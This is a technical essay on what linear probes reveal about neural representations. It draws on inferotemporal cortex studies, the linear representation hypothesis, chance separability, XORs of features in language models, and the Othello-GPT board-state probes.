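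A format that makes identity easy to read can lose other information. In one of DiCarlo and Cox's simulations, every IT neuron responded to its preferred face in the same way whatever the pose, so identity was easy to read but the pose was lost. In another, the neurons tolerated only limited changes, as real IT neurons do, and a linear reader could recover both identity and pose. DiCarlo and Cox therefore argued that the limited tolerance of real neurons is an advantage.

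Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, measured how well linear decoders could read properties that do not determine an object's category, including its position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio. Decoding improved along the ventral stream and reached human levels in IT, even for position, which researchers often think of as a low-level property that the early areas handle. IT also predicted the pattern of human performance across properties better than earlier areas did.

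The retina's signals already contain an object's position, so the improvement along the stream is presumably a change of format. The data processing inequality supports this only if one considers everything that feeds into IT. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that about a third of the possible connections between visual areas exist, so the areas do not form a chain. IT could therefore hold information that the area just before it lacks.

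These results show that a linear reader could extract the information, but the brain might extract it differently. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, gave people 64 object recognition tests using thousands of images and found that weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predicted how well people did. This makes a linear reader of IT a plausible model of how the rest of the brain uses it, although another kind of reader might predict the same performance.

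Pagan, Urban and colleagues (2013), in *Signals in inferotemporal and perirhinal cortex*, separated the total information in an area from the part that a linear reader can use. They recorded neurons while macaques looked for target images in sequences of distractors. This task is hard for a linear reader. Suppose there are two images, A and B, and either can be the target. The answer is "yes" if the monkey looks for A and sees A, or looks for B and sees B. This is the exclusive-or problem with the answers reversed. If some neurons signal the image in view and others signal the image the monkey is looking for, together they determine the answer, but no weighted sum of their activity gives it.

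Pagan and colleagues found similar amounts of total information about the task in IT and in perirhinal cortex, which receives signals from IT. But a linear reader could get more information about whether the target was in view from perirhinal cortex than from IT. The information also arrived earlier in IT, which fits a flow from IT to perirhinal cortex. Measuring only the total would have missed the main change between the two areas.

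The contrast between inferotemporal cortex (IT) and perirhinal cortex is one of degree. *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations* (Roth and Rust, 2018) reports an experiment in which two rhesus monkeys searched for targets that appeared at different positions and sizes and against different backgrounds. IT contained a linearly separable signal for whether the target was in view, and the signal reflected the monkeys' confusions. Perirhinal cortex may make the signal easier to read, but a linear reader can already find it in IT.

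### Objections to a linear reader

**The next layer can compute nonlinear functions of the hidden state.** An MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b)$ and adds the result to the hidden state. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer uses the same formula, plus final constants and a softmax. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, so a probe with 1,000 hidden units is smaller than the MLP that reads the same hidden state. Attention isn't linear overall either, because it multiplies queries by keys. If two activations are each $+1$ or $-1$, a head can multiply one by the other and get a score that is positive exactly when they match.

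Ivanova and colleagues raise this objection for language models, where most transformations from one layer to the next are nonlinear. They note that it also applies to brains, because many neurons compute nonlinear functions in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also hold that a single neuron can implement some simple nonlinear readers, such as one whose response depends on how close the incoming pattern is to a preferred pattern.

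So the next layer can use more than a linear probe finds, but a nonlinear probe gives the wrong location for a computation. Suppose the hidden state at layer 4 holds two bits, and the MLP at layer 5 computes their exclusive or and writes it into the hidden state. A linear probe for the exclusive or fails at layer 4 and succeeds at layer 5, where the network computed it. A nonlinear probe already succeeds at layer 4, and would do so even if the MLP at layer 5 did something else, because it measures what the next layer could compute rather than what that layer has to start from.

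Another reason to stop at linear readers is that combining them never gives a stronger reader, whereas combining readers with one hidden layer gives deeper readers that can eventually compute almost anything. A researcher who allows one hidden layer therefore has to explain why a second is not allowed. The boundary between transformer layers is a reasonable answer, and a nonlinear probe the size of one MLP is a good way to test what the network could compute in one more layer, but that is a different question from what it has already computed.

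**A dense linear probe may be too strong.** A neuron in the cortex receives input from thousands of others, but these are only a small fraction of the neurons in a neighbouring area. So Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that linear readability shows what a downstream neuron could read if it received input from "a sufficient portion of the pattern". In a transformer every neuron has a weight for every activation, but many of those weights may be close to zero, and a probe can use combinations of activations that no neuron uses.

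Linear probes are not particularly weak when the hidden state is large. With 4,096 activations and a constant, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 hidden states, unless the states happen to be specially arranged. Testing on new examples can show that a probe has only memorised its labels, but not that it has found a reliable signal so faint that an ordinary neuron's response to it would be lost among its responses to everything else.

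This objection is weaker for IT, because the classifiers worked with only about 200 neurons. In an artificial network, a researcher can limit how many activations the probe uses and report how quickly its accuracy falls as the limit is lowered. If the probe can read a variable from 50 activations, the next layer could plausibly read it too. This is less plausible if the probe needs all 4,096 activations and very large weights, even though the variable is still linearly readable.

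If the reader were all the remaining layers, the adding network's pixels would already make the sum explicit, because the network as a whole can extract the sum from them. This is a problem for defining usable information as whatever the rest of the network can extract, since that definition arguably makes all the remaining layers the reader.

This objection mostly shows that "usable by the network" is incomplete unless it specifies how many nonlinear steps the reader may take. A linear reader takes none, though that choice is still a convention. Each hidden layer adds one step, so by also testing readers with one and two hidden layers, a researcher can report how far a variable is from being explicit instead of choosing a single cut-off.

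### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers also justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode variables as directions in their hidden states. If this is true, a linear probe is the right tool because a more complicated probe would have nothing more to find. The argument based on how the next layer reads hidden states does not need this hypothesis, since it concerns what is easy to read, not how everything is stored.

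Lee and colleagues trace the current use of the phrase to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They counted two new papers using it in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the claim, that networks represent all their variables as linear directions, from a weak version, that networks represent some of them that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any variable without a linear encoding is not one of the "some". It also gives a researcher little reason to expect that the variable she is about to probe is encoded linearly.

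The supporting evidence consists mainly of examples. Lee and colleagues collected results from many models, including these:

| Variable | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board, as own and opponent's pieces | Othello-GPT | Linear, 99% accuracy at layer 4 of 7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 Small, Pythia | Linear, clearest in the middle layers |
| Location of places, release dates of books | Llama 2, Pythia | Linear, accuracy levels off about halfway through |
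| Frequently paired facts, such as a country and its capital | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | Linear map from one to the other |
| Rarely paired facts, such as a company and its CEO | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | No linear map found |
| Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B | Circle |

The pairs of facts are the most informative examples because they suggest when the hypothesis holds. Linear maps tended to exist when the two items often appeared together in the training text and to be missing when they rarely did. Lee and colleagues caution that this may be only a correlation and that other factors may matter.

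There is also theoretical support, but only for the final layer. A language model gives each possible next word $y$ a score $h \cdot u_y$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $u_y$ is a fixed vector for that word, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax's denominator cancels when two words are compared, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{king})}{P(\text{queen})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}})$$

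How strongly the model favours "king" over "queen" is therefore always a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state. A variable that the model expresses through such preferences is linearly readable from that state. The formula does not cover earlier layers, whose hidden states pass through nonlinear functions before reaching the output.

Yet the evidence for linear encoding is strongest in the middle layers, where the theory does not apply. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes and interventions work best there across many studies, and that researchers most often found nonlinear encodings in the last layer. They consider this mismatch between theory and evidence an open problem. Middle layers may use linear encodings because training favors information that later layers can retrieve with little computation, but Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative.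 Training could also produce a nonlinear code and an MLP that decodes it, because it adjusts the layers that write a variable together with the layers that read it.

Lee and colleagues' own solution is to make the hypothesis specific. A researcher must name a model, a location in it, a variable and a set of inputs, and then claim that some linear function of the hidden state predicts the variable to within a stated error. A linear probe can test this claim and refute it. But the claim is almost exactly that a linear probe succeeds, so the hypothesis in this form cannot be a reason to use one.

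### Avoiding a circular argument

Researchers sometimes justify linear probes by assuming that networks store variables as directions, then cite the many variables those probes find as evidence for the assumption. Lee and colleagues classify nearly 40 papers as making this assumption to justify linear methods and 11 as providing examples that support it. Two papers are in both groups.

We can interpret a successful linear probe without assuming the strong hypothesis, that networks encode every variable as a direction. If a probe predicts sentiment on new reviews, sentiment is linearly readable in the hidden states it was given. But using the hypothesis to interpret failed probes is circular. Suppose a network encodes 100 variables, 40 as directions and 60 in some other way. Linear probes will find the 40 and miss the 60. Someone who already accepts the hypothesis will conclude that the network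 does not encode the 60, and that every variable it does encode is linear. The probes would seem to confirm the hypothesis although it is false for most of the variables.

A stronger probe can show that information is present even when a linear probe fails to find it. Yuan and Søgaard report that in the first Othello-GPT study, nonlinear probes classifying each square as black, white or blank had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one. Linear probes did little better than guessing. Because the nonlinear probes succeeded, missing information could not explain the linear probes' failure.

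Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, and linear probes succeeded. The arithmetic is the same as for the sum and the ink colour in the adding network. Let $m$ be $+1$ for the current player's piece and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $p$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The product $mp$ is $+1$ for a black piece and $-1$ for a white one. Even if a hidden state holds both $m$ and $p$ as activations, no weighted sum of them gives their product.

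The researchers changed the variable after the probe failed, which can make the weak hypothesis hard to refute. But the new labels led to a definite prediction that could also have failed. The old conclusion also still stands, because a linear probe still has difficulty reading the colour of the pieces from the same hidden states.

Other comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes have given mixed results. Nonlinear classifiers did little better than linear ones on recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT). Adding a hidden layer to the probe helped little in predicting parts of speech from ELMo's representations. It helped more in predicting grammatical dependencies, either because the network stored some of the information nonlinearly or because the probe computed it.

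Other linear methods do not provide independent evidence that networks represent information linearly. Sparse autoencoders describe each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, so they find interpretable directions partly because they can only find directions. Yuan and Søgaard used linear maps instead of probes to match the hidden states of separately trained Othello models, in some cases without any paired examples. A close match shows that the models arrange their hidden states in similar ways, but not that any of them represents the board linearly, because two models could share the same nonlinear code.

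Interventions give better evidence than probing alone, because a probe can find a direction that has no effect on the output. If adding the direction to the hidden state changes the network's behaviour in the predicted way, the later layers respond to it. This evidence supports the hypothesis only for the variables that researchers have tested.

One reason to choose a linear probe is that the next layer begins with weighted sums. This argument avoids circularity because it changes what we can conclude when the probe fails. We can conclude that the next layer would need further computation to get the variable, but not that the network lacks it.

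## Linearly readable but not computed by the network

A variable can be linearly readable even though the network never computed it, as when the adding network receives the total as an extra input. That case is easy to spot because the researcher put the total there. In practice, variables become readable without anyone planning it, sometimes before any training.

### Variables the input already gives away

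Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 bits, with one output copying a single input bit. Even in an untrained network, a linear probe on the last hidden layer read that bit with at least 98% accuracy on test data. The random weights had mixed the bits together, but a weighted sum could still recover this one. Anyone who probed only the trained network might have concluded that training made the bit readable.

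A probe can read out a variable that the input doesn't contain if the input contains something close to it. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) reports an example from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine. One call often depends on the result of an earlier one, and probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B predicted these dependencies with a score of about 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. But a linear model given only five numbers about the calls' places in the sequence scored 0.792. One that was also given the tool names and the overlap in wording scored 0.830, and the hidden states added 0.039 to that.

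The same experiment included a control with shuffled labels, and none of 500 shuffles matched the real score. This control could not have detected the shortcut, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with position as well as with the hidden states.

In the LessWrong forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) describes a similar worry about probes for truth. China has many large cities, so in a set of statements about where cities are, the ones that mention China may be true more often than not. A probe could then score well by detecting the word "China". If the presence of a word matches the target in 90% of the examples, a probe that detects only the word is right 90% of the time overall but wrong on every example where they differ, so the researcher needs to score those examples separately.

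### What a linear probe can fit by chance

With thousands of activations, a linear probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the hidden states. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact odds. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which here means that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent. The number of ways to split them into two groups with a flat boundary through the origin is

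$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

The proof adds the points one at a time. Suppose some boundary splits the first $N$ points in a particular way. The new point falls on one side or the other, so the split continues in at least one way. If a boundary that makes the same split can also pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on whichever side we like, and the split continues in two ways. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(N, d-1)$ of the splits have this extra continuation:

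$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$$

A single point has two possible labels, so $C(1, d) = 2$, and the formula follows by induction.

There are $2^N$ ways to label the points, so a random labelling is separable with probability $C(N,d)/2^N$. This equals the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. For 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions, that means at most 4,095 heads in 8,191 tosses, which by symmetry has probability exactly one half. (A probe's constant term acts as one more dimension and raises the probability to about 0.509.) The probability drops sharply around 8,192 points, from about 98% at 8,000 to about 1% at 8,400.

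Marks trained probes on about 2,400 statements, using hidden states with 5,120 activations, so a perfect score on the training statements would be worthless.

Testing on new examples removes the problem, because a probe that has only fitted random labels falls back to 50%. It can even score below 50% when the dataset is balanced, as Marks's was, so that a word like "India" is equally common in true and false statements. If five of ten statements about India are true, and the training set happens to contain all five true ones and three false ones, the probe learns that "India" suggests "true", but the two statements left for the test are both false. Readers of the post noticed accuracies below 50%, and Marks traced them to this effect.

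A held-out test does not rule out shortcuts, because they usually hold in the test examples too. It also does not help when the network makes a variable truly readable even though this serves no purpose.

### Random layers and XOR

Random labellings become linearly separable when the dimension is high enough, so sending the inputs through a nonlinear layer into a larger space can make a function readable. The earlier XOR example used two neurons with weights chosen for the purpose, but a large layer does not need specially chosen weights.

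Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, gave a one-layer network 100 input bits, three of them on at a time, and trained it to make the AND of every pair readable by a weighted sum. There were 4,950 pairs and only 1,000 neurons. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, typically around 0.1 or −0.25, with no discernible pattern in which input got which. For any two inputs $a$ and $b$ this produces four kinds of neuron:

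| $a$ | $b$ | $n_1$: ReLU$(0.1a + 0.1b + 0.05)$ | $n_2$: ReLU$(0.1a - 0.25b + 0.05)$ | $n_3$: ReLU$(-0.25a + 0.1b + 0.05)$ | $n_4$: ReLU$(-0.25a - 0.25b + 0.05)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other 98 inputs add noise, which averages out over the many neurons of each kind. The four columns of outputs are linearly independent and there are only four cases, so any pattern of answers is a weighted sum of the columns. The AND is $4(n_1 + n_4 - n_2 - n_3)$, and the XOR is $\frac{20}{3}(n_2 + n_3 - 2n_4)$. Newgas trained the network only on AND, and XOR became readable as well.

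Even AND was linearly readable without training the first layer. When Newgas froze that layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the readout weights showed a similar pattern, and learned first-layer weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. Newgas concludes that any Boolean function of sparse features in sufficiently random directions may be linearly readable, with some error. Sparsity matters because the network began to learn cruder solutions once about ten of the 100 inputs were on together.

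Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Suppose the weights of a single ReLU layer are drawn from a normal distribution and only a fixed number of inputs are on at once. If the layer is wide enough, weighted sums of its neurons give the AND of every pair of inputs to within any chosen error $\varepsilon$, except with negligible probability. The width has to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

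For inputs $a$ and $b$, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the rest. If only one input is on, the two groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both are on, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the total is positive. Since $a$ XOR $b$ equals $a + b - 2(a \text{ AND } b)$, the XOR is readable wherever $a$ and $b$ are. A probe that finds the weighted sum for the XOR will pass any held-out test, because that sum also gives the XOR on new inputs.

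### XORs of arbitrary features in language models

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that language models often make the XOR of two readable variables readable too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it. The experiments used 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks probed the hidden state of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, at the final full stop.

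It is hard to see why a model would need to compute whether exactly one of "this begins with Alice" and "this contains *not*" is true. Yet a linear probe could read this XOR with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements, while the best probe without access to the XOR would reach about 75%. Marks got the same result with random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", so Shah had been right.

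If networks generally make XORs of features linearly readable, probes have a new way to fail outside their training data. Suppose a hidden state stores $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$ along perpendicular directions, each as $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and a researcher trains a probe for $a$ on examples where $b$ is always false. The two variables agree on every training example, so the probe adds them and gets $+2$ or $-2$. When $b$ is true, they always disagree, so the probe's score is always 0.

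Probes don't usually fail this way. Marks found that a probe for truth trained on the "Alice:" statements also worked on the "Bob:" ones, though probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Shah's explanation was that basic variables have larger activations than XORs. Suppose the activations along $a$ are $\pm 2$ and those along the XOR are $\pm 1$. A probe that weights each direction by its size scores $\pm 5$ in training, where $b$ is false. When $b$ is true, the XOR term changes sign and the probe scores $\pm 3$, which still has the right sign.

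The four kinds of neuron in Newgas's network give the same protection. Reading the XOR from them takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading $a$ does, so the usual penalty on large weights favours a probe that reads $a$. For example, a probe trained with $b$ off can weight each kind of neuron by how much its output changes when $a$ turns on, which is 0.1, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.05. Its score is 0.005 when $a$ is off and 0.03 when $a$ is on, which puts the threshold at the midpoint, 0.0175. When $b$ is on, the scores are 0.0075 and 0.025, so the probe still classifies $a$ correctly.

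Marks and the readers of the post disagreed about why the XORs are there. The simplest explanation is the random-layer effect. Marks tested it by shuffling LLaMA-2-13B's weights, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the weights' overall statistics. The probe could still tell Alice from Bob and detect "not", but it did not beat the 75% baseline on the XOR. One reader sent random bits through ten random ReLU layers and found the XOR readable only when the input contained many copies of the same bits. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes a very wide layer and few active inputs. LLaMA-2-13B is probably too narrow, given how many things its hidden state holds at once, to get these XORs by chance.

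Another suggested explanation was interference. If the same attention heads carry both $a$ and $b$, the two compete for attention, so the model writes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, and a probe can detect the difference. This predicts that XORs should be weakly readable even in small models. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, a probe exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer and only at training step 16,000, which is weak support. Marks favored a third explanation, that the model computes many useful variables that happen to correlate with combinations of $a$ and $b$, and the probe adds up these weak signals. Marks acknowledged that near-perfect accuracy would require a surprising number of these variables.

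The XORs may also be useful. A model might compute many combinations in its early layers, before it is settled which ones later layers will need, and leave most unused. Negation changes a sentence's truth value roughly as an XOR with the presence of "not" would. One supporter of this view predicted that unused XORs would fade as a model's loss became very low, or if training rewarded sparse activity.

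The finding is not universal. Another reader tested a different model on the XOR of two variables, whether the name Alice appeared and the sentiment of an Amazon review. Probes scored over 90% on each variable but at most 75% on the XOR, though the reader had low confidence in the result. A name is visible in a single word, whereas sentiment takes some reading, so XORs may be easiest to read linearly when they combine the most obvious features of a text.

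### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists had found the same phenomenon earlier and mostly saw it as an advantage. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues coined the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of variables during a complex task. In their 2013 study of monkeys performing a memory task, the responses of neurons that mixed variables nonlinearly spanned more dimensions than those of neurons tuned to one variable or to a weighted sum of variables.

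Neurons that respond linearly to two yes-or-no variables place the four possible cases in a plane. A linear readout can then make 14 of the 16 possible classifications, all except XOR and its opposite. Adding one nonlinear neuron lifts the cases out of the plane and makes all 16 available. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* notes that the number of classifications available to a linear readout grows exponentially with the dimension of the neural representation. An animal could then learn any new rule by adjusting one set of readout weights.

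But randomly connected neurons would also be expected to mix variables. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of a reservoir, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Of its 1,000 neurons, 99.9% showed mixed selectivity. Finding mixed selectivity in a monkey is therefore little evidence that the monkey's brain has learned to combine those particular variables.

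Learning may even work in the opposite direction. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment in which two macaques learned to predict a reward from the XOR of a colour and a shape. Researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons from the first session onwards, and the number of dimensions in the neural activity fell as the animals learned. Once the brain has settled on one combination, it seems to stop keeping the others available, which is consistent with the prediction about fading XORs.

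### Signs that a network computed a variable

The arithmetic in a random layer does produce the XOR, so the network has computed it in a weak sense. But researchers usually want to know whether training shaped the network to produce that variable. Marks's discussion suggests that a natural sign of this is how much of the hidden state's variation the variable accounts for. In LLaMA-2-13B, the presence of "not" lined up with the direction along which the hidden states varied most, and the distinction between Alice and Bob lined up with the direction of third-most variation. The XOR became visible only from the sixth direction on.

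Lampinen and colleagues tested this kind of measure where they knew the answer. Besides copying one bit, their network had to output a harder variable, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. It learned both perfectly. They then measured each variable's share of the variance in the last hidden layer by predicting the hidden state $h$ from the variable $f$, which reverses what a probe does:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f - h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

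Here $W$ is the best linear map, and $h$ has its mean subtracted. The copied bit accounted for far more of the variance than the odd-or-even variable, and a plot of the two main directions showed only the copied bit. Its share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the harder variable.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard variable first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also represent a hard variable in more ways, because it can build it from different intermediate steps, so they counted the variance due to every pattern of the four relevant bits. With this measure, the gap stayed large if the network learned both variables together and vanished if it learned the hard one first. *Representation biases* (2025) notes similar biases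 in larger models trained on more natural data, although Lampinen and colleagues found that some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed them.

The share of variance a variable explains is therefore a poor sign of whether the network computed it. In this experiment, the variable that needed no computation explained a large share, while the one the network certainly computed, since it output the right answer, explained very little. We'd expect a small share from an incidental XOR, but also from a difficult variable that the network learned late.

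A variable's margin is somewhat better. Hänni and colleagues separate variables that are merely separable, where some weighted sum is always higher for "yes" than for "no", from those that a weighted sum reproduces closely:

$$\lvert r \cdot h - f \rvert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input}$$

If a variable is only linearly separable, the margin between its true and false values can be arbitrarily small. The AND of two such variables may not be linearly readable, even after another MLP has processed the hidden state. If both variables can be read with a small error $\varepsilon$, two neurons are enough to make their AND and OR readable. A tiny margin is therefore fair evidence that later layers could not compute much from the variable. A probe's accuracy does not measure the margin, because a probe can classify every input correctly even when the margin is tiny. A large margin is weaker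 evidence that the network computed the variable, because a random layer can achieve any $\varepsilon$ if it is wide enough.

Comparing layers helps too, though incidental XORs should also become readable partway through the network, once both variables have reached the same token. Repeating the measurement on a network with scrambled weights rules out the random-layer effect. Random baselines are useful for other methods as well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

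Yet Marks's XOR passes both tests. It was readable in the trained model but not in the scrambled one. Under the explanation Marks favoured, it is still a by-product of other computations, which means that training can make a variable readable without selecting for it.

The most demanding test is whether the same direction works in new contexts. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports on monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same or different. A readout of the decision from the prefrontal cortex also worked for pairs of numbers that had not been used to build it, which would be unlikely if the code were tied to particular pairs. Linear patterns often fail this test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection by adding and subtracting vectors, but under 30% in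 a larger one.

Generalization to new contexts is the best of these signs that a probe has found the variable itself, because a probe that relies on a shortcut or an accidental correlation may fail in any new context. It cannot rule out that the network copied the variable from the input, since a copied variable passes in every context. Only a comparison with the input would reveal copying.

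## Computed by the network but not linearly readable

A linear probe can also miss a variable that the network has computed. In the invented example of the sum multiplied by the ink colour, no linear probe could recover the sum, although the network had computed it. Othello-GPT is the best-known real case. Researchers have probed it repeatedly since 2022, and their results show what the linear probes got right and wrong.

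### The first probes of Othello-GPT

Othello has an 8 × 8 board and pieces that are black on one side and white on the other. Four pieces start in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing piece in a straight line between the new piece and another of the player's pieces, and the player then flips the trapped pieces. A square's colour can therefore change many times, so working it out from a list of moves requires replaying the game. Finding the empty squares is much easier, because an occupied square stays occupied.

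Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, with 512 activations in each hidden state, on 20 million randomly generated legal games of Othello. The network received each game as a list of moves, such as C5 or D6, with no description of the board or the rules, and had to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games could not explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

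They then trained probes at every layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% they had on an untrained network. The error rate of probes with one hidden layer fell from 11.3% at the network's first layer to 1.7% at its seventh, but stayed between 25.4% and 26.4% on the untrained network.

About 53% of the squares hold pieces, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. The probes on the untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time, so they did about as well as someone who could see which moves had been played but knew nothing about flips.

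*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the usual caution about nonlinear probes for this case, and the untrained network is the best answer to it. Its hidden states almost certainly determine the whole list of moves, yet the same kind of probe could not work out the board from them. The trained network must therefore do most of the work of replaying the flips, though the probe may still do a last step. A third network, trained on a much smaller collection of human championship games, fell between these two. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe on it had an error rate of 9.4%.

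Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probe to change the network's predictions. They chose a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square, and moved the hidden state $x$ in small steps that made the probe more likely to report $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's answer, $\mathcal{L}$ is its cross-entropy against $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The edit had to be repeated at several successive layers, because each layer also draws on earlier hidden states that still describe the real board. If $B'$ has $N$ legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves in the network's top $N$ predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

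Another 1,000 interventions used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These cases are the stronger evidence, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which lists of earlier moves would have no basis for its predictions on such boards. However, a flexible nonlinear map can sometimes produce the intended output without finding a variable that the network uses, so the interventions alone don't establish that the map found one.

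### Colour is ownership times turn

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network, labeling a piece "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These probes reached 90.9% accuracy at the earliest layer tested and 99.6% at the best one. On the same hidden states, linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0%.

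As before, ownership $m$ is $+1$ for the current player's piece and $-1$ for the opponent's, and the turn $p$ is $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. Setting $m$ to 0 for an empty square gives the colour $c$ of every square:

$$c = mp$$

The four cases with a piece on the square are:

| Ownership $m$ | Turn $p$ | Colour $c = mp$ |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ (black) |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ (black) |
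| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ (white) |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ (white) |

This is the exclusive-or problem with the answers reversed, so no threshold on a weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ classifies all four cases correctly. If the cases are equally common, a linear probe trained to minimise cross-entropy assigns probability 1/2 to each answer in every case.

This explains the 75% figure. If the hidden state also has a direction for whether the square is empty, a linear probe would correctly classify the 47% of squares that are empty and, by guessing, half of the other 53%, for a total of about 73.5%. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention heads, before any MLP had run.

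A probe with two hidden units can compute the colour exactly:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - p) - 1$$

This also gives 0 for an empty square, where $m$ is 0. The trained network had already replayed the flips, so the nonlinear probes of 2022 only had to multiply two numbers. Their success implies that the hidden states also encode whose turn it is, since ownership alone does not determine the colour.

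The algebra treats ownership and colour symmetrically. Because $p^2 = 1$, it is also true that $m = cp$, so if the network had stored colour and turn, linear probes would have recovered colour but not ownership. The turn works like the key in the one-bit cipher. If a linear probe were trained only on positions where Black is about to move, $p$ would always be $+1$, and the probe could read colour from $m$.

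Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that whether a move is legal depends only on which pieces are the player's own and which are the opponent's. The rules therefore favour storing ownership, since the network can then apply the same weights on both players' turns.

Other evidence for ownership does not depend on the probes' labels. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes. They could also flip a piece by adding a single vector to the hidden state at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit, and worked about as well as the gradient method. Erasing a piece left 0.02 errors, against 0.11 for the gradient method.

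### Repeating the experiment

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own networks from scratch and found the same contrast between colour and ownership, so it isn't a peculiarity of one set of weights. In October 2026, Pranjal Garg ran new probes on the original network in *How High Is 0.6?*, using 1,000 random games. The table gives the best accuracy (%) across layers in each study:

| Study | Linear, colour | Nonlinear, colour | Linear, ownership |
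|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6 | 98.3 | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8 | not tested | 99.5 |
| *How High Is 0.6?* | 74.5 | 89.2 | 98.6 |

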